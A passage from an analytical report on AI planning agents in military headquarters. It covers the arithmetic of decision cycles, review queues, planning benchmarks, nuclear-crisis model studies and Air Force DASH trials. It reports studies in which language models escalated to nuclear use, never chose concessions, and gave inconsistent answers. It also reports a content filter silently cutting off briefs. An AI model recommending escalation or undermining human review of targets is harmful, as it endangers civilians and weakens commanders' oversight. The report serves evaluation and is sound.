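Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law. If a step takes a fifth of the time and becomes ten times faster, p is 0.2 and s is 10, so the total falls by 18%, to 0.82T. A ten-day cycle would then take 8.2 days, and making the step instant would save only two days. If a tool made four-fifths of the cycle ten times faster, the total would fall by 72%. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the cycle a tool affects before asking how fast it is.

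Herrman gives an example from January 2022, when his planners needed a Polish airfield for a possible evacuation from Ukraine. They spent most of a day searching scattered sources for runway and fuel data, and then officers spent weeks visiting the sites. Herrman believes an agent could have reduced all this to seconds. An agent could have shortened the search, but if the visits took two weeks, removing a full day of searching would have saved only about 7% of the total time. Avoiding the visits as well would have required current, reliable data on each airfield. His planners had expected European Command to have this data but found that it did not.

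The formula holds only if the steps follow one another, the tool leaves the other steps unchanged and the staff does the same amount of work as before. In a real headquarters, any of these can fail:

- If drafting runs in parallel with a longer intelligence review, faster drafting saves nothing.
- Better drafts can save more than the formula predicts, because reviewers send fewer back.
- If a commander also abolishes an approval level that took two of the ten days, that saves more than the tool does.
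- If the staff uses the tool to develop six courses of action instead of three, and wargaming them takes six days instead of three, the ten-day cycle grows to 11.2 days.

Agents that run the wargames, as Scale AI intends for Thunderforge, could prevent the last problem. So could a second wargaming team.

### A queue for the reviewer

The first model leaves out congestion. A reviewer who needs five minutes on average to check a target nomination can clear 12 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a nomination spends waiting and under review, in hours, is 1 divided by the difference between the reviewer's hourly capacity and the hourly arrival rate. With six arrivals an hour, that is 1/(12 − 6), or 10 minutes. At nine an hour it is 20 minutes, and at 11 it is 60, so less than doubling the arrival rate makes the delay six times as long.

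If nominations arrive at 12 an hour or more, the queue grows without limit. At 15 an hour, about 24 nominations, or two hours' work, would be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. To bring the average back to 10 minutes, the reviewer would have to clear 21 an hour, which leaves less than three minutes for each. This can create pressure to rubber-stamp nominations without anyone ordering it. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that under operational pressure, people increasingly treat human judgment as "the bottleneck to remove."

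The model assumes one reviewer who takes nominations in order and never drops any. It also assumes that nominations arrive at random around a steady average, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If nominations arrived at exactly even intervals and each took five minutes, none would wait, even at 11 an hour. Real arrivals are probably less regular, since one satellite pass may produce a whole batch.

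Changes to the process can shorten the queue. With 11 nominations arriving an hour, a second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the average time from 60 minutes to about six. A filter that removed five of the 11 would bring it back to 10 minutes, though someone would have to check the nominations it rejected. If every nomination needs two approvals in a row, each from a reviewer with the same capacity, the average is 120 minutes, and removing one level halves it.

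*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, quotes one European general's wish to identify 3,000 targets a day, or 125 an hour. Checking each target once would require at least 11 reviewers on duty around the clock if a check took five minutes, and at least 125 if it took an hour.

A headquarters can also do staff work before a war starts. RUSI reports that Israeli systems "bank" targets in advance, and it attributes the pace of strikes in Operation Epic Fury to decades of accumulated data. Preparing targets in advance shortens the wartime cycle and leaves more time to check them, but the stored information can go out of date. In RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia ask whether people deliberate any faster when software shortens the targeting cycle. If they do not, producing targets faster only increases the number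 waiting for a decision.

### Aircraft, munitions and fuel

Faster planning does not raise the maximum number of missions an air base can fly in a day. Suppose a base has 24 fighters, and each flies a four-hour mission and then spends four hours on the ground while crews refuel, rearm and inspect it. Each fighter can fly at most three missions a day, so the base can fly at most 72. Repairs and crew rest would lower that number.

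Faster planning can make a force run out of munitions sooner. If a force has 300 missiles, receives 20 a day and fires 50, its stock lasts ten days. If a faster staff finds enough targets for the force to fire 80 a day, the stock lasts five. After that, the force can fire only the 20 that arrive each day.

Fuel sets a similar limit, because tankers and pipelines can deliver only so much in a day. A better plan can stretch the supply by choosing shorter routes or pairing aircraft with closer tankers, but that saving depends more on the plan's quality than on how quickly the staff wrote it. Jensen and Strohmeyer quote a warning that a division's main command post can already outpace the units that supply and protect it.

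Planning speed still helps when movement takes a long time. In 1918, George Marshall had two weeks to move 600,000 American troops 50 miles for the Meuse-Argonne offensive. If agents had finished the plan a day sooner, the troops could have left a day sooner, even though they would have marched no faster.

### What to measure

To tell whether software shortens the decision cycle or only moves the work elsewhere, an evaluator has to measure the time from when a headquarters receives the information or order to when a unit acts. The time the software takes to write a draft is little evidence either way. The evaluator also needs separate times for work and for waiting at each step, and a count of everyone's hours, including those of contractors and people who prepared data before the operation.

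| Measure | If the cycle is compressed | If the delay has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first information to action | Falls | Changes little |
| Waiting time before each approval | Stays level or falls | Rises as drafts arrive faster |
| Hours worked outside the planning staff | Stay level or fall | Rise |
| Approved missions waiting for aircraft, weapons or fuel | Stay level or fall | Rise |

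A shorter decision cycle could also mean that reviewers are checking less. Evaluators would need to record how long each review takes and how often it changes or stops a proposal, and they could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A staff might also use a day saved by AI to test another course of action, in which case the cycle would take just as long but the plan might be better. Experienced planners should therefore grade the plans without knowing which ones AI helped to write.

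The comparison should use similar tasks and similarly experienced staffs, and it should include a period of heavy work. In the queue example, the reviewer copes easily with six nominations an hour, so a trial at that rate would miss the hour-long delays that occur at 11 an hour.

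## How language models score on planning tasks

The value of a planning agent depends partly on the quality of its first draft, because a fast draft saves little time if officers have to rebuild it. Researchers have begun to measure this quality with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The most detailed benchmark for staff work is MA-Bench (October 2026), which covers mission analysis. Other researchers run AI-written plans in a simulator or test models in invented nuclear crises. In nearly all of these tests, the model works alone, without a staff.

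### How MA-Bench works

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote ten fictional crises set in real places. For each, the model receives ten to twelve documents of the kind a planning staff would get, such as the order from higher headquarters, intelligence summaries, lists of forces and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures contradict each other.

In a crisis called Gulf Guardian, the President has declared a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians, after Russia and China vetoed a United Nations resolution. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, but it needs a further decision before carrying them out. A good brief keeps the no-fly zone separate from the regime-change plans, because mixing them would support the accusation that Washington wants a pretext to invade.

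The model then writes a brief, and the researchers cut anything past 3,000 words. Experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail items in advance. 1,100 describe something a brief should contain, and 157 describe a specific mistake, such as treating a moderate-confidence assessment that an Iranian proxy was responsible as a confirmed fact.

Each item has a weight. A critically important requirement is worth 9, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. A wrong move costs 5, or 9 if it is critical. The score is:

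(weight of requirements met − weight of wrong moves made) ÷ total weight of all requirements

Suppose a crisis had only three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2. A brief that met the first and third would score 11/16, or 0.69. One critical wrong move would subtract 9, lowering the score to 2/16, or 0.13. Scores can fall below zero, so serious mistakes still count against a brief that meets few requirements.

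### What the models got right and what they left out

The test covered twenty models, each of which wrote at least three briefs per crisis. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first with 62% of items right, where avoiding a wrong move counts as a right answer. Its weighted score was 0.57. Grok 4.6 got 58% and Claude Opus 5 got 56%, while Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, came last with 38%. Because the test has only ten crises, each weighted score has a margin of error of about ±0.08. The test can separate the top of the list from the bottom, but it can't show that Muse Spark is better than Grok.

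Scores depended heavily on the type of question. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled the results of 16 models, excluding four they had added to compare versions within a family. The 16 models met 58% of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts, and 33% when they had to infer a judgment that no document contained. Scores declined in the same order for every model.

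The pooled results also varied by part of the brief:

| Part of the brief | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Limits on what the force must and must not do | 72% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% |
| Restated mission | 55% |
| Known facts | 49% |
| Risks | 46% |
| Assumptions | 42% |
| Forces and resources | 41% |
| Decision points and places to watch | 38% |
| What the commander must find out before deciding | 31% |

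The models did best when they could reuse a statement from the packet, and worst when they had to predict which decisions the commander would face and what information each would need. If a staff doesn't identify an information requirement, it's possible that nobody will send a drone or an analyst to look for that information.

About 60% of the failures on positive requirements were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. The researchers sorted failures by keyword and could not classify 28% of them. In one Gulf Guardian brief, Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph on coalition partners three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners," although the paragraph named seven governments. An officer who checked the citations would have found them correct, and would have noticed the gap only if they knew the brief should list the countries. Checking each sentence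 is therefore not enough to find omissions, which makes such drafts slow to review properly.

The models also made three to five of the mistakes listed by the experts per brief, about two of them critical. These mistakes were common in the section on known facts, where models made 44% of those listed.

The provider's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs in mid-sentence, without a refusal message. The filter stopped all five briefs on one crisis and four of the five on another. Leaving those nine out raises the model's score from 0.43 to 0.51, about level with Claude Opus 5. A version for government customers might use a different filter, but the result gives some support to the worry, raised in the Anthropic case, that a restricted model could stop working during an operation.

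The word limit explains some of the omissions. Without it, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.70. But longer briefs take longer to review, and GPT-6 Astra's brief grew from about 2,300 words to 7,100 while its score rose only from 0.49 to 0.56. The limit was not the main reason for the weakest sections, since briefs that never reached it did equally badly there. Letting models reason for longer changed scores by at most 0.08, sometimes for the worse.

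### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5.6, a language model, graded the brief against a list of items and their correct answers, without access to the original documents. To check its grading, four planners with formal joint military education graded the same 190 items. They split two against two on 26, and GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority on 78% of the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with individual planners averaged 0.40, close to the planners' 0.43 with one another. Models from Google and Anthropic produced nearly the same ranking when used as graders, and none of the three noticeably favored its own company's models.

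The grading of wrong moves is less reliable. On 22 items about critical wrong moves, GPT-5.6 agreed with the planners' majority only 64% of the time, and it apparently found the mistake much more often than they did (45% versus 9%). The scoring was confusing because a "pass" on these items meant the brief had made the mistake, and the researchers later corrected 13 of them. The figure of three to five wrong moves per brief may therefore be too high.

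A bigger problem is that the benchmark has no human baseline. The planners graded briefs but didn't write any, so nobody knows whether a good staff team would score 65% or 95% under the same word limit. The planners disagreed often enough that 100% is probably unrealistic. The benchmark can compare models with one another, but it can't show whether any of them is better or worse than a staff officer.

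Scale AI, the contractor for Thunderforge, produced most of this work and has an interest in the results, though it's hard to say whether high or low scores would serve it better. High scores would suggest that models are ready for staff work, while low scores for plain models would support the case for the more elaborate systems it sells. The benchmark can also be used to grade multi-step planning systems, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested only single models with a single prompt. They released the documents, items, briefs and verdicts, so other researchers can check the grading or add human briefs.

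### Planners made of several agents

Older research deals with developing courses of action, the step after mission analysis. In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory published *COA-GPT*. Their program gave a language model the mission, the forces, the terrain and excerpts from doctrine. The model proposed courses of action, and a commander could ask for changes in ordinary language. The program then turned the chosen course into commands for a military version of the video game StarCraft II.

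Goecks and Waytowich reported that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than reinforcement-learning systems, which must first learn by playing many games. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that the test measured how simulated fights ended, not whether the plans met doctrine. Soldiers took part only in later trials.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, split the job among several agents. Their system, developed at Zhengzhou University in China, plans an air raid on a defended command center in four stages:

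1. A "Pathfinder" agent proposes routes that avoid the worst air defenses.
2. An "Analyst" estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and duration.
3. A "Planner" picks a route and gives each bomber and fighter a timed list of actions.
4. A "Validator," which applies fixed rules, looks for errors such as an impossible maneuver or too little ammunition, and sends the plan back for repair if it finds any.

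The system then tests the plan against a simulated opponent, a small language model that Huang and colleagues trained on recordings from the simulator, with extra weight on the movements of important targets such as bombers. The opponent predicts where the aircraft will go and moves its defenses to meet them. The attacking side must follow its plan to the end without changes, so the result reflects the plan rather than later improvisation.

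Huang and colleagues report that their system improves mission success by 19.4% over a single model that writes the plan in one step. This is a relative increase, from 72% to 86%, measured without the adaptive opponent. Average aircraft losses in the same test fell from 2.28 to 1.33. Against the adaptive opponent, the system succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 49% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost slightly fewer aircraft.

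Adding agents did not always help. Without the Pathfinder, the other agents' success rate fell to 65%, below the single model's 72%. Most of the benefit of using several agents seems to depend on giving the later ones good routes to choose from.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans on paper, and compared both rankings with the simulator's. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were swapped. The language model ranked one plan fourth, but it came sixth in the simulator because its aircraft flew into concentrated fire. Seven plans are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a staff should not rely on one model's assessment of another model's plan.

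The simulator is also much simpler than a campaign. It has a flat map, and each raid lasts at most 20 seconds of simulated time. It tracks positions, damage, ammunition and weapons fire, so a plan that ignored tankers or a hospital beside the target could still score well. Two of the single models did better in the "difficult" setting than in the "easy" one, so the labels may not be a good guide to how hard each setting is.

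The rule-based Validator may be the most useful part for a headquarters, because an officer can read its rules and see why it rejected a plan. Park and colleagues also want to combine fixed rules with learning models, partly because it is hard to explain how a purely learned system reached its answer.

### Nuclear crisis simulations

A well-organized plan can still recommend too much force. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis and found considerable agreement overall but significant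 differences in particular choices.

Three studies from 2026 used newer models, although these are still older than the leading ones in MA-Bench. All three included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its results varied enormously:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a crisis of many turns | At least tactical use in 64% of games |
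| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a short scenario | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move of a board game against a country without nuclear weapons | 93–100% of runs |

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports on 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

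GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

Some of the escalation came from Payne's simulator, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals for each model include them. The objection is fair, since Payne himself states that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. But accidents can't explain why no model ever offered a concession.

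*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying details such as which country the model was advising. The models were GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, ERNIE, GLM and Qwen. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, they almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, but they chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

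The more worrying result for a headquarters may be how often the answers changed. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options. In escalation scenarios, all five answers matched just 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once might assume the model would always give the same answer.

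*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario where a nuclear launch was the winning move and carried no risk of retaliation. In the prompt, the model's leaders expected to win, and there was no mention of civilians. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs, whatever the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to launch. When its side was already far ahead, it launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese or French. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. Two allied staffs could therefore get opposite recommendations from the same model if they asked the same question in different languages.

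These studies are poor evidence about how a real crisis would go. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, so a game between models provides data only about models. They also suggest, plausibly, that the escalation comes from the training data. The public writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on backing down. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

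Models may escalate less in more realistic scenarios. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in which the models had doctrine and historical cases to work from. Nuclear use, when it happened, usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay doesn't name the models or give any rates, so his results are hard to compare with the others.

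Panda and Reddie's objection matters less to a headquarters that plans to use one of these models, because the headquarters needs data about the model. But the range of results for GPT-5.2 shows that a result from one setup is a poor guide to performance in another. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately, with the instructions, documents and tools it will have when deployed.

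### What a model's score leaves out about a staff

A staff officer can ask follow-up questions, correct a draft and call another directorate. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that model rankings cannot replace tests of people and software working together. They suggest dividing the work into small tasks that evaluators can score and having people combine the results. They searched almost 80,000 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy or closely related work.

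A model's score can't predict how well an officer and the model will do together, because that depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose each, working alone, would meet 60% of the requirements for a brief. If their omissions were unrelated, the officer would catch 60% of what the model missed, and together they would reach 84%. If they missed the same requirements, they would stay at 60%. The result could also be close to 60% if the officer read the model's draft first and stopped looking for what it left out, even though the officer could have added a lot.

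The tests also cover only part of the delegation scale. In MA-Bench, the model drafts a document, and in the nuclear studies, it recommends or chooses a move in a game. No model had to send an order to a real unit or redirect a sensor on a live network. A headquarters that wants an agent to do these things would also have to test how often the agent takes the wrong action and whether anyone can stop it in time.

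## Trials that compare planners with and without AI

Testing whether an AI tool helps a staff requires timing officers with and without it, then grading what they produce. The most detailed public figures come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which software produced options in seconds while people took 10 to 19 minutes. But the experiments tested battle management, which is tactical work, and their main measures don't cover what happens after the options are ready. There is much less evidence on campaign planning, and the details needed to judge the main figure, a 36% saving in mission analysis, are not public.

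### How the DASH experiments work

In each round of the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams come to an unclassified Air Force site in Las Vegas and have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each 2025 round dealt with one of these decisions, and a 2026 experiment called MASH combined three.

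| Round | Decision tested | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue or resupply | Four companies and an Air Force coding team; US and Canadian operators | Crews without the tools, then with them |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon system to use against an identified target | Six companies and an Air Force team; US operators | Crews alone and crews with software |
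| DASH 3, September 2025 | Complete tactical courses of action | Six companies and an Air Force team; US, Canadian and British operators | Operators' options and software's options |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence | Six companies and an Air Force team; Air Force and Space Force operators | One captain's estimate of the team's earlier pace |

The Air Force ran the experiments, graded the results and wrote most of the public accounts. These accounts give the share of options judged "valid" or "viable" but not the criteria for either term.

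### Speed and errors in the first two rounds

In DASH 1, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made.

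The sevenfold figure is useful because it measures people and software working together. But the crews did the unaided scenario first, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the simulator. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

The speedups reported for DASH 2 are larger and harder to interpret. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that led the experiment, said the operators needed about 16 minutes to come up with three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the software 120 times faster per batch, or 400 times faster per option. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the 400 figure. Col. John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster.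 The officers may have been describing different tasks, or one of the figures may include time the operators spent using the software.

Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Software teams produced 30 times as many options as people did alone, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Ohlund estimated that a single change to one vendor's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

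Ohlund also said the software's error rate was similar to people's. If so, it still made many more errors in total, because it made many more suggestions. If it gave a battle manager 300 options for a problem and 90% were valid, about 30 would be bad ones to avoid.

General Claude was more cautious than the official press release. He told reporters in September 2025 that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable," and gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. The War Zone reported his remarks in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. "Hallucinations" is the outlet's word and doesn't appear in the general's quoted remarks. It fits his example badly, because the software chose a real weapon but didn't account for a condition that could stop it from working. An officer would probably notice an invented weapon at once,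 but would have to know how the weapon's sensor works and check the forecast to notice the cloud problem.

Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better. He still thought a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

### Why DASH 3 favored the software

The third round gave the people and the software harder problems, such as planning an airstrike, relocating aircraft from damaged bases, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

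These two percentages compare the best tool with the operators as a group. Without an average for all the tools, a buyer can't tell whether 97% was typical or exceptional. The 97% figure also describes the software's output alone, so it doesn't measure how well a crew would do with the tool. A crew might catch the remaining bad options or spoil a good one by editing it. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point.

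Ohlund explained much of the human score in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, cyber operations and electronic warfare. One junior airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The organizers allowed an hour and deliberately put the operators under pressure. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations instead of the classified performance data they were used to.

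Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot parts of them under pressure, while the best software retained everything. But the company behind the 97% score had first standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. The time of under a minute presumably excludes this preparation.

So 48% is probably too low for an experienced joint staff using its own data, and 97% may be too high for software that has to use a headquarters' data in whatever state they are in. The result is still relevant because a crew in a war could easily have only an hour to solve an unfamiliar problem, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help.

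DASH 3 is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of error Claude described. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so the organizers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund said weather "wasn't a primary focus," although SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that it was a key focus. He also said his team saw no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but a tool that doesn't invent facts can still fail to account for the weather.

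### Combining the tools in 2026

In MASH, one tool suggested possible actions, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each, and a third added the support they would need. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the companies' tools. This sequence is closer to headquarters work than a single decision is, because one tool's mistake can become the next tool's input. If three tools were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, the chain would be right only 73% of the time.

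The main published result is an estimate by one captain, Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. By then, the team had also had a week's practice, and the developers had been changing the tools in response to feedback. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Ohlund said in July the data analysis was still going on but the first trends resembled earlier results.

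Another DASH round in 2026 compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' software. The organizers changed the rules of engagement partway through, which is a useful test because an option that was lawful and permitted at the start might not be an hour later. Henley describes the design in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* but gives no figures for speed or validity.

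### The claim that mission analysis took 36% less time

Mission analysis is part of campaign planning, so a good trial of it would be more relevant here than any DASH round. According to *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), the news digest item that promotes Scale AI's e-book, "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality.

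The item doesn't name the organization. It also leaves out how many teams took part, who was on them, how the testers assigned them to groups, and how the graders judged quality. It is unclear whether the teams used Thunderforge. The item discusses the program and the test together, and Scale AI advertises the e-book as containing results from the project, but neither statement identifies the tool used in the test. The e-book may contain some of the missing details, but the company offers it through a form that asks for the reader's employer and rank, and the summaries that most readers will see don't include those details.

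The more teams a trial has, the less likely luck alone is to produce a 36-point gap. Suppose the time teams take has a standard deviation of about 30% of the average. With four teams in each group, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points, so the gap could plausibly be luck. With 20 teams in each group, the standard error would be about 9 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

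The models in MA-Bench failed mostly by leaving things out, and graders who only formed a general impression of a brief could miss those omissions. Blind graders with a list of what the brief should contain could give good evidence of equal quality.

Scale AI also overstates the result in its advertising. On its download page, it promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%," but the test covered only one step, mission analysis. If that step took a quarter of a staff's planning time, a 36% cut in it would shorten total planning time by 9%.

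The claim is still plausible. A saving of about a third is far more modest than the DASH figures, and control groups are what such a test needs. But Scale AI sells the product, and outsiders can't check the result without knowing who tested what.

A Small Wars Journal article about a student experiment gives more detail about its setup. Fourteen students did a mission analysis by the usual Army methods with minimal AI support, while two others did the same task with AI agents they had built on Palantir's Vantage platform. The article presents the findings as a blueprint for speeding up mission analysis. A team of two that could match a team of 14 would save a lot of labor, but comparing only two teams can't separate the effect of the agents from the skill of the students. Large groups also spend time coordinating, so a two-person team without AI would have been a useful third group.

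### Pacific Sentry and the Army's experiments

Pacific Sentry 2025, the exercise in which the Pacific headquarters planned to use Thunderforge, came closer to real conditions. The staffs used online AI tools in the first half, in April, and were to add Thunderforge's simulations and course of action assessment in the second. Defense One published its account the week before the second half began, so it describes how officials intended to use Thunderforge.

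The exercise also helps the components earn their certification as combat-ready. This makes a controlled trial difficult to run, because a commander whose units need to pass has little reason to withhold a useful tool from some of them. An exercise like this can show whether a staff can use Thunderforge under pressure, but testing whether the tool improves planning would require a comparable staff working without it.

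In July 2026, the Army tested COA-GPT, the planning program that its researchers first tried in StarCraft II, with soldiers at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California. Leaders at several levels of command can draw on a shared map to show the software what they want, which may prevent some of the misunderstandings that come from typed instructions. The aim is to cut planning time from "days or hours to seconds," according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The article, which the laboratory published during the exercise, includes no measured times or comparison group.

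*Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes the 4th Infantry Division's Ivy Sting exercises, in which AI models reviewed sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander decided whether to order fire. That puts the models on the "recommend" step of the delegation scale. *LANPAC 2026* (Lacdan, 2026) reports that the Army's I Corps tested in spring 2026 whether its soldiers could deliver coordinated attacks while limiting their digital footprint. Such exercises help the Army find out what its units can do with new equipment, not how much AI improves a plan.

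### What a longer list of options is worth

A commander usually carries out one course of action, so most of the 300 options for a problem will go unused. The extra options can still help if one of them is better than anything the staff would have thought of. Suppose each option has a quality score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of n options then scores, on average:

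100 × n/(n + 1)

The best of three options averages 75 out of 100, the best of ten averages 91, and the best of 300 averages 99.7. Going from three options to ten adds about 16 points, while going from ten to 300 adds only about nine. Even these gains assume that the options are independent and that the commander can recognize the best one. A commander who picked at random would average 50 regardless of the number of options. Many of the 300 are probably small variations on one idea, such as the same strike with a different tanker.

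The time needed to check the options is the other limit. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly 17 hours to look at 6,000 solutions. The DASH 2 tools avoided this by ranking their recommendations according to the commander's intent, so an operator could look at only the first few. In that case, the quality of the top options matters more than the share of valid options in the whole list. The published results don't include a figure for that quality, so the count of 6,000 is of limited use.

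Some participants did value the wider choice. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor on something, he thinks first of an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. Ohlund sees the unused options as a reserve in case the situation changes. If a tanker base closed, for example, a commander could switch to a plan that doesn't need it. Ten options that differ in important ways would probably serve both purposes better than 300 similar ones.

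### From battle management to a campaign plan

The DASH results should carry over best to parts of campaign planning where the problem is already well defined. Pairing aircraft with approved targets for the next day's air tasking order is much like the task in DASH 2, with a list of targets, a list of weapons and rules for deciding whether a match works. CSET also expects AI to speed up the air tasking cycle and ammunition resupply with fewer people, though it bases this on case studies.

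Mission analysis is less similar to the DASH tasks. A campaign staff has to define the problem itself, whereas the DASH organizers chose the problem and gave everyone the commander's intent and the performance of each missile. The staff may not learn for weeks whether it was right, and experts can disagree about whether its plan is valid. Software that scored 97% on a DASH-style task could still do badly at mission analysis.

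In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, British researchers Turner, Leggatt and colleagues evaluated possible benefits of AI for operational-level planning as part of a government project on faster command and control. They treated people, procedures and software as one system, which suits a headquarters better than testing the software alone.

The DASH measurements also stop well before a unit acts. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan, Ohlund told Breaking Defense, and none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use. The published results give no times for the other 12 steps. If all 13 took equally long and ran in sequence, making one instant would save less than 8% of the total time, though the steps surely differ in length.

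Approval may be the hardest part to speed up. Ohlund pointed out after MASH that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a commander who does. If a tool takes eight seconds to propose jamming a radar from space, another headquarters may still have to agree, and that headquarters may need the satellite for something else. Crews will have to ask for outside help more often as software suggests more operations of this kind.

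Ohlund expects operators to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop." He told SIGNAL Media that the computer would then make all the recommendations and put them in order, and a person would "just make some final decisions." Unlike in Scale AI's version of "on the loop," the software would still only recommend, but operators would do less to build the plan and so might know less about what to check. A trial could measure this by having some operators build options with the software while others only choose from its finished list, then comparing how many of a few planted errors each group finds.

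## Air operations center software and the automated air tasking order

Much of the daily air tasking order consists of call signs, radio frequencies, refueling times and other details in fixed formats, so it should be one of the easier staff products to automate. Software has generated the finished document for more than 20 years, but officers still do most of the planning behind it.

### From a whiteboard to KRADOS

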